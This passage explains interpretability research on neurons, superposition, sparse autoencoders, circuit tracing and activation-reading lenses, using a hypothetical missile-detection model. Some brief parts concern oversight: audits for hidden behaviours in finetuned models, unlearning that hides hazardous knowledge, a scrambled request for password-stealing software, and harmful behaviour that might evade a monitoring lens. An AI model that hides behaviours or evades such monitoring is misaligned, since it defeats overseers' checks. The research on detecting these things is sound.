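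The pentagon can still have a lower average error than a network that gives features 1 and 2 a dimension each and ignores the other three, because the bad combinations may be rare. If each feature is present, independently and at strength 1, in 1 percent of pictures, only about one picture in a thousand contains two or more features. Measuring error as the sum of the squared differences between input and output, the pentagon's average is then 0.0056. The other network's is 0.0297, even with the best constant output for each ignored feature. If each feature is present in half of all pictures, the pentagon's average error is 1.47 and the other network's is 0.75. The two designs have equal errors when each feature appears in roughly 27 percent of pictures.

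Researchers call a feature sparse if it is usually absent, and most properties of the world are sparse. For example, few satellite images show a launch or a gas flare. A large network also has far more dimensions than the toy model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, compared with 0.309 for neighbours in the pentagon, so many features can share the space before the leaks between them do much harm.

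The toy model shows that superposition can be useful, but not that gradient descent on satellite images produces it. This version also only stores features, while a real layer computes new ones too. A forum comment, *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, argues that a thoroughly trained network with sparse features would be inefficient if it avoided superposition altogether. The comment treats it as more surprising that single neurons ever match single features.

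Some overlap in the residual stream is unavoidable. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. The missile model has 655,000 neurons that write into 4,096 dimensions, so their vectors would have to overlap even if every neuron had one clear meaning. The recent dispute is mainly about whether the neurons themselves are tangled.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues reported that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They concluded that these had nothing in common. When they optimised an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, they saw eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

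On 15 October 2026 one of them, Nick Cammarata, reversed this judgement. He wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the standard examples of polysemanticity and superposition. He now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, and to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Round shapes inhibit it. According to the Hindustan Times, a dobermann's face and a snail's shell leave it inactive.

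The flames and the pool table are good evidence that the neuron responds to V shapes, since nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". But Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. This is a weaker claim than saying that it detects V shapes in general. Testing the neuron on a plain V against an empty background, or on a cat with a rounded chin, would help show which claim is right, much as artificial curves helped in testing the curve neurons. Any single description of the neuron would also have to cover the cat legs.

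The 2020 paper also introduced the idea of superposition, using a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread across a set of dog neurons. The researchers thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons read a feature stored this way. If he is right, the spread-out car was never a feature in the sense used here, because the network did not use it.

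He attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which the range of inputs a neuron responds to grows in small steps during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then also to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses contained "pr" words when decoded.

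Cammarata watched neurons grow during training. If each new use starts next to an existing one, he observed the chain of associations rather than making it up afterwards. This matters because a determined person can find such a chain between any two topics. The account is less helpful to people who have to rely on the neuron's label, since someone who knew this neuron as "the iy neuron" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself".

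His most direct evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the network's size and training data but added later architectural improvements, which engineers had developed to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer then became easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, single neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. He reports that they instead represented broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had several.

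This experiment is well chosen because the two accounts predict different results, although Cammarata himself judged what counted as interpretable. It also means that legibility depends on how engineers build a network, since the deep layers came out messy again when he retrained the old architecture. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar problem in AlexNet, another early image classifier. Explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The missile model's developers could not infer from a clean retrained InceptionV1 that their own network was clean.

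### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and researchers count each sign, called a pole, separately because the two can do different jobs. In the essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

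In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That figure and this one both describe what is "interpretable", but they differ in almost every other way. The Hindustan Times reports a more recent count for the model that project studied, and it falls between the two figures.

| | 2023 project | 2026 recount | 2026 audit |
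|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | neurons | neurons | neuron poles |
| Test | a short explanation accounts for over half the variation in activation | one main meaning | one main job, related offshoots allowed |
| Passed | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent must come from better tools, a different test, or both. The recent sample had 500 neurons, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way, far too small to explain the rise. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and 5,203 of the model's 307,200 neurons passed. A neuron for the word "Titanic" could fail that test if it were also weakly active for other voyages and for steam engines, since the explanation would miss part of the variation in its activity. The same neuron could easily pass in the recent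 counts, with those voyages and engines treated as related to its main meaning.

Counting poles instead of whole neurons also raises the figure. A neuron may respond to ships when positive and to tax law when negative, and both poles count as clean even though the two subjects are unrelated. If 90 percent of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have two clean poles.

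Cammarata says much of this himself, writing that the number depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". He included a score because early readers felt lost without it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

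Some of this disagreement is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds five criteria in use for a unit with a single meaning. Depending on the criterion, the unit must fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist division into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" plainly fails as a detector of two letters, but it might still play a single role in the computation, and only experiments on the model could show that.

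### What Goodfire measured

Cammarata works at Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability and that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. He calls his essay a working hypothesis. On 10 November the company published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It lists three ways neurons could have failed as a unit of study. Neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to inputs that no short description covers, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron becomes active.

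The paper examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token, or piece of text. For each token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the selected experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

Most neurons therefore contribute little to any one token, which leaves a researcher far fewer to examine. The result doesn't show whether the remaining neurons each have one meaning. A neuron that responded strongly to both cats and cars would still be among them whenever either appeared. In the toy model, superposition is useful only when activity is sparse, so people on both sides of the dispute could have expected this result.

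The 2.9 percent is also an average. If the loss started at 2 per token, it rose by 0.058. If that increase were spread evenly across tokens, the model would give each correct token about 6 percent less probability. If it all fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330. An officer who cares about rare images would need to know which of these patterns applied.

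Tigges and colleagues traced how earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later neurons use its output, then grouped the resulting small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Some neurons were truly polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This is better evidence about meaning than the sparsity test because it is based on what the network does with a neuron's output rather than on whether the neuron's inputs look alike.

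AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a second model used a description to distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy. Random passages are seldom about Colorado, so a description as vague as "places in the American West" would do almost as well on this test as the correct description of the Colorado neuron. Passages about Utah or about Denver's football team would be a harder test. The 2020 researchers used near misses of this kind when they tested the curve neurons on sharp corners. The abstract of the Goodfire paper reports accuracy only against random text.

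The simulation test is stricter. The researchers removed a neuron, which raised the loss, and then replaced its activations with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description alone. In the range where neurons are strongly active, this reversed 73 percent of the recoverable increase in loss. A vague description would do badly because the simulator has to predict how active the neuron is on each token. But the remaining 27 percent is a sizeable gap, and the test replaces one neuron at a time, so it doesn't show how errors would add up if thousands were replaced.

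The agents could also use a description of a neuron to write text that activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the description is at least partly right about what activates the neuron, but it doesn't rule out a second, unrelated cause.

All three description results are best supported for extreme activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that the descriptions grow less precise as activations weaken. Goodfire gains commercially if customers believe that networks are readable, which is a reason to want outside replication. The company has published an atlas of the neurons, so other people can at least compare each neuron's description with the text that activates the neuron.

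Earlier work by others gives the essay some support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, the separate networks that researchers had trained to untangle those neurons.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Later in November, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, they found a neuron in layer 28 that activates for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have no obvious connection, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards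 the word "John", which the automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention.

Counted this way, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Earlier work, by contrast, had suggested that a direction might mean one thing in layer 10 and another in layer 20. Facts were spread over many neurons, in that Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

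The words "at once" make this compatible with a good deal of polysemanticity, because a neuron can respond to two unrelated things on different occasions and still contribute only one concept each time. The John neuron is harmless because the word it promotes is correct in both contexts. A neuron in the missile model that responded to both exhaust plumes and sunlit roofs, and pushed the output towards "launch" each time, would count as equally clean, even though the officer wants to know which of the two activated it.

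A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful in practice. It selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training anything new. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

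The auditing results are more relevant to high-stakes use. An auditor could more easily find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a finetuned model by comparing its neurons with those of the version before finetuning. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only a model's answers could easily miss this. Using neurons for audits doesn't depend on how one defines a single meaning.

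### How many neurons, and on which text

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models. The study is pseudonymous, was its authors' first post on the forum LessWrong, and has had little outside review, so its numbers need checking. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

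| Dense model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons that a model needs falls with size, from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. Although the larger model is cleaner when measured by share, the number matters more to someone who has to explain an output, because more neurons take more work to read.

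The study also gives reason to doubt the 92.2 percent figure. Goodfire's model has one shared expert that is always on, in addition to the experts its router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. Once it is included, their procedure keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the experts' neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the researchers sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router they say depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not apply there.

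The choice of text matters as well. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability so they can anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks what documents Goodfire used. The critic suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt itself. The critic also proposes judging an explanation by whether it tells a person more than reading the prompt would. A neuron labelled "Colorado" may not meet that standard on ordinary text about Colorado.

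The missile model would have a version of this problem. Its developers would label neurons using the images they have, most of which would show ordinary weather and terrain. A real launch or a previously unseen scanner fault might activate neurons in combinations that never occurred during labeling.

### What a name leaves unexplained

Suppose the developers do label the missile model's neurons and find that neuron 9,021 in layer 23 detects bright, narrow shapes on a dark background. Even if the label is accurate and the neuron detects nothing else, the officer couldn't use the label to tell whether the model reacted to a plume, because the ridge of a sunlit metal roof also fits that description.

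She would need to know how the model combined that neuron with others. If the missile model were as sparse as Goodfire's headline figure, about 52 million of its 671 million neuron activations for this image would remain after removing the weak ones. Far fewer may account for the score, as Ahmad and colleagues found for verdicts about true and false statements. But someone would have to find them, and their names don't show whether each one raised or lowered the score. In the two-neuron network, the heat signature and the cloud edge both had clear names, but the effect of the heat still changed sign depending on the cloud.

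Nanda also worries, the Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is fanciful, but incomplete understanding is a problem even without such a plan. The missile model has about 1.3 million neuron poles. If 2 to 4 percent of them were not understood, as in Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, between 26,000 and 52,000 would have no reliable label, and any of those might matter to this score.

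If the neurons are as clean as Cammarata thinks, the developers can skip the untangling and begin with questions they know how to test. They could look for neurons that respond to plumes but not to roofs, check whether any were active for this image, and change their activations to see whether the 0.94 falls. The labels would help them choose which neurons to test first, but the officer would still have to wait for the result.

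## How much of a model's computation can be traced today

If Cammarata is right about neurons, the missile model's developers can start tracing its computation using its neurons directly. The designers of most tracing tools assumed instead that neurons mix unrelated features, so they first train a second network to separate those features and then trace the computation from one feature to the next.

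### A dictionary for activations

That second network is usually a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few items from a long learned dictionary, in which each item $i$ has a direction $d_i$ of length 1. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained, an encoder first computes a strength for every item:

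$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + b_e)$$

Most of these strengths are zero, so researchers call the list $f$ a sparse code. A decoder then adds the items back together:

$$\hat{x} = b + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + f_3d_3 + \dots$$

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to lower a loss with two terms:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes the total strength of the items, so the encoder learns to leave most of them at zero.

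In a small example, a layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three items: plume at $(1, 0)$, glare at $(0, 1)$ and cloud at $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, $b$ is zero, and every entry of $b_e$ is $-0.3$. For the activation vector $(2, 0.1)$, the encoder computes 1.7 for plume, $-0.2$ for glare and $-1.58$ for cloud, and the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. The decoder returns $(1.7, 0)$. The squared error is 0.10 and, at $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.17. A developer now has one active item to read instead of two neuron values.

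The items have no names after training, so developers label each one, as they would a neuron, by the inputs that activate it most strongly. They can then steer the model by raising or lowering an item's strength and putting the altered sum back in, and watch how the output changes. If lowering the plume item's strength lowers the launch score, that is some evidence that the model uses the item.

The penalty can distort the dictionary. Suppose plume and glare often occur together at strength 1, giving the vector $(1, 1)$. Using both items adds a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single item pointing halfway between them rebuilds the vector just as well at a strength of 1.41, with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. So if the dictionary has room, training favours a separate item for "plume with glare", and the plain plume item stays inactive on those images. A developer who checked only the plume item would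 conclude that the model had detected no plume.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe features that respond to a general category except for certain members, such as U.S. cities other than New York and Los Angeles. They also wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and searched a later kind of feature dictionary for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and larger dictionaries seemed to make the features even narrower.

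Bricken and colleagues started with a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the smallest model that posed the problem. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors and closely studied one dictionary of 4,096 features. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable and that several had no counterpart among the neurons. They deliberately chose a weak method because recovering a sparse code exactly is NP-hard, so a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself could not access. They also looked for a single metric for whether an SAE was working, but found none satisfactory.

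In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to a production model and released Golden Gate Claude, a version with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified until the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes the circuit tracing of 2025 as a follow-up to that research. Golden Gate Claude was good evidence that one feature could drive the output when researchers forced it far above its normal strength, but it did not show how much of an ordinary answer such features account for.

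### Dictionaries of untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method for finding learned features should do badly on it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on copies with randomised weights, and on the weights saved before training began. As a control, they fed the trained models random noise in place of each word's vector, with new noise each time a word appeared.

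In a standard automatic test of the dictionaries, a language model wrote a description for each of 100 sampled items. In a second pass, the model was given passages with certain words marked and judged whether the marks fitted the description. In many settings, items from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, and only the noise control fell near chance. Measures of reconstruction gave similar results.

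A random network can get a good score because it still processes similar inputs in similar ways. The word "the" enters as the same vector each time, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for an SAE to assign it a feature. The description "the word 'the'" is then accurate, but it describes the input rather than anything the network learned. A missile model with random weights would probably also yield a feature accurately described as "bright patch".

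The dictionaries did differ in that items from deeper layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few in random models. Heap and colleagues accept that some SAE features clearly come from learned computation, and say the usual averages miss this. The gap between trained and random models was also plainer in small models, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer transformer. Earlier work on chess-playing transformers, which Heap and colleagues cite, also got much better features from trained networks than from random ones. So the result doesn't discredit SAEs, but it does make a high labelling score close to worthless until someone has run the same test on a randomised copy of the model, which takes little effort.

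Developers with a specific question may need only a probe rather than a dictionary. A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations and predicts one chosen property, such as whether an analyst saw a plume. Probes take little compute to train, but Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, repeats the standard warning that an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe also needs labelled examples of something the developers already suspected. A dictionary is attractive mainly because it might reveal regularities that no one has named, but mistaken labels for those regularities are also the hardest to catch.

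### Following one output through the model

An SAE's code lists the features active at one place in the network but does not show how one leads to the next. Anthropic developed circuit tracing to try to show these connections. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for this purpose. An SAE reconstructs existing activations, while a transcoder uses the residual stream before an MLP block to predict what the block will add. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from the residual stream at layer 5 can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP block and every later one. Substituting these predictions for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model that has features where the original had neurons and leaves the attention blocks unchanged.

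Researchers trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and an average of 88 were active on each token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, they trained up to 30 million, with an average of 235 active on each token. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Haiku.

The replacement model, run on its own, chose the same next token as the 18-layer original on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, to exclude tokens too easy to be interesting, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But the test also excluded every prompt the original got wrong, and those are the prompts an officer worried about false alarms would most want to know about.

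To study one prompt, the researchers build a more exact "local" version. For each MLP block, they measure the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the block's actual output, then add it back as an error term. They also fix the attention shares and the rescaling factors at the values they had in the original model. The local version then reproduces the original's output perfectly, but this is not evidence that anyone understands the original, because the error terms contain whatever the transcoder missed.

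The gain is that influence becomes simple arithmetic. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its contribution to the input of a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where the weight $w_{s \to t}$ is fixed for this prompt, and the contributions into $t$ add up to its total input. An attribution graph draws the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs as nodes, with these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth, at the price of about 20 percent of the behaviour explained, and researchers then group the remaining features by hand.

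### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would reach that answer by thinking of Texas first, but the model might have memorised it from a similar sentence.

The graph contained the intermediate step, Texas. Features for Dallas fed a group of features for Texas, features for the word "capital" fed a group that promotes saying a capital city, and both groups fed features that promote saying "Austin". The graph also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, and the model seems to have used both routes.

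These findings describe the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them in the original model. They had labeled and grouped the features beforehand. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

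In their best test, the researchers replaced the model's Texas features with California ones. They identified the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had been relying only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this replacement should not have produced the capital of California. Similar swaps with places that are not U.S. states also worked, although some needed a stronger intervention.

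This is close to what the officer wants because it names intermediate steps, each open to a test it could have failed. But the example was hand-picked. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though the exact figure is hard to determine, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. In a study of rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half the cases. In the other half, they could not tell whether Haiku had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the word.

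Anthropic has since made the method available for open models. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), it again qualifies its claim, writing that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

### Where the graphs fail

Ameisen and colleagues list their method's failures in unusual detail, and the worst involve attention. They asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B next to the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model did this through attention, and the method takes the attention shares as given. If a cloud edge reduced the share of attention that the missile model's launch-pad patch gives the bright streak, a graph of that image would start from the reduced share and would not show that the cloud had reduced it.

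Error terms cause a different kind of gap. They feed into later features but nothing feeds into them, so tracing backward stops at an error term. For one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues show as representative, 61 percent of the influence could be traced all the way from the input to the output. The method failed almost completely on another prompt, a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused the request, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and predicted badly on text that looked nothing like it. A scanner fault, one of the three explanations the developers are trying to tell apart, might cause the same problem for a transcoder trained on normal satellite images.

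A graph also shows only active features, although an inactive one may be decisive. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to notice that the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers noticed this by comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". If the missile model normally lowers its score when a glare feature is active, a high score may result from that feature being inactive, and a developer would need a well-chosen comparison image to find out.

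The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, a task with only 10,000 possible questions, so they could record what each feature did on every one. For 36 + 59, they found one path that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. But when they had labelled features from examples of ordinary text, they had made numerous mistakes, such as labelling a feature for "6 plus 9" as one for "sums ending in 5". Image features can't be checked as thoroughly because nobody can test them on every possible image.

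The addition study also shows how well the results of interventions match predictions. Suppressing the features for the 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. Suppressing the features for the 9 should likewise have given 92, but the model answered 91. Across many pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. When the researchers disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but became much less similar over further layers.

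Some of the agreement is only weak evidence that the graph is right. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers, and reported the layer with the largest effect. Their technique also holds part of the network at preset values during a test, which guarantees that certain direct effects match the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's actual output, such as the change to "Sacramento".

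The steps for tracing a computation are the same whether the nodes are neurons or learned features, and researchers still disagree about which work better. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders did considerably better than neurons with weak activations removed, but Arora and colleagues later found neurons as good as SAEs for sparse circuits. Using neurons would eliminate reconstruction errors but leave attention unexplained.

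### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Even a circuit that passes its tests may not be the only one that does. The two-neuron network from earlier gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is on:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

A different pair of neurons does the same job:

$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Two pairs of neurons can detect in different ways whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The first pair, with output $A$, counts the inputs that are on and subtracts when both are. The second, with output $B$, detects either input without the other. Suppose a network contains both pairs, adds $A$ and $B$, and answers "yes" when the total exceeds 0.5. Deleting either pair leaves the answers for on-off inputs unchanged. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit could therefore return either pair, and two teams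 could publish different explanations that pass every test. Testing for necessity can't decide between them, because neither pair is necessary.

The explanations give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose $x_1$ measures a heat signature, and an input has a heat signature of strength 3 but no cloud edge. Then $A = 3 - 4 = -1$ and $B = 3$. The full network totals 2 and answers "yes", but a developer who had chosen $A$ as the circuit would have predicted "no".

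Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete the analogy that Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to Denmark. Transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model really does pass the concept from layer to layer, with Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might compute its answers differently from the model it imitates.

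### Reading activations as words

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a cheaper way to read intermediate steps, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later on. If someone nudges the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the final vector moves too, and calculus gives the rate at which it does. The researchers averaged that rate over many positions in a thousand prompts:

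$$J_\ell = \mathrm{average}\left(\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right)$$

To read an activation at layer $\ell$, the method multiplies it by a matrix $J_\ell$, then applies the model's output matrix to get a ranking of words. It needs one such matrix per layer, computed once, and no dictionary of features.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. They used a lens, a tool that translates a model's activations into words, and found "spider" at the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required one unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5,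 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The part of an activation that a few of these word directions can express never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation. For a typical concept, it held 6 or 7 percent of the variation in the concept's vector, but swapping that part alone put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part to the global workspace in neuroscience. In that theory, the brain broadcasts a small selection of its activity for use in speech and deliberate reasoning. A plan about where to go shopping would be broadcast, while the circuits that adjust posture work unnoticed. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

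Readings from the lens need care because it can show a concept that doesn't affect the model's output and miss information that does. In one experiment, the model was given passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model identify the language as French, and name Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires keeping track of length, but no numbers appeared in the lens.

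The researchers also report that the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they are related. Roughly the first third of the layers gives mostly noise, and some readings from other layers make no sense. The researchers recommend the lens for monitoring but do not call it sufficient, partly because a well-practised harmful behaviour might occur without using these word directions. *J-Space*, an outside walk-through that readers can follow on an open model, reproduces a small example of the method.

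Averaging may also hide some concepts. If a concept's opposite effects cancel out, like those of the heat signature in the two-neuron network, a lens made from averages would miss it, even if it mattered a great deal to a single output.

Natural language autoencoders aim to describe a model's activations in whole sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) motivates the method by noting that SAEs and attribution graphs produce complicated objects that still need interpretation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. According to a LessWrong summary under the same title, AI agents using the method beat the baselines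 in a test of identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

A description that lets the second model rebuild the activation must carry information about it, but some of its statements may still be false, and a human reader may understand the words differently from the second model. The researchers who developed the Jacobian lens warn that free-text methods risk confabulation, meaning fluent claims with no basis in the activations. Such descriptions are also hard to prove wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* classes a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe as only "implausible", because no one can rule out that the model was representing dogs in some way.

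### What carries over to satellite images

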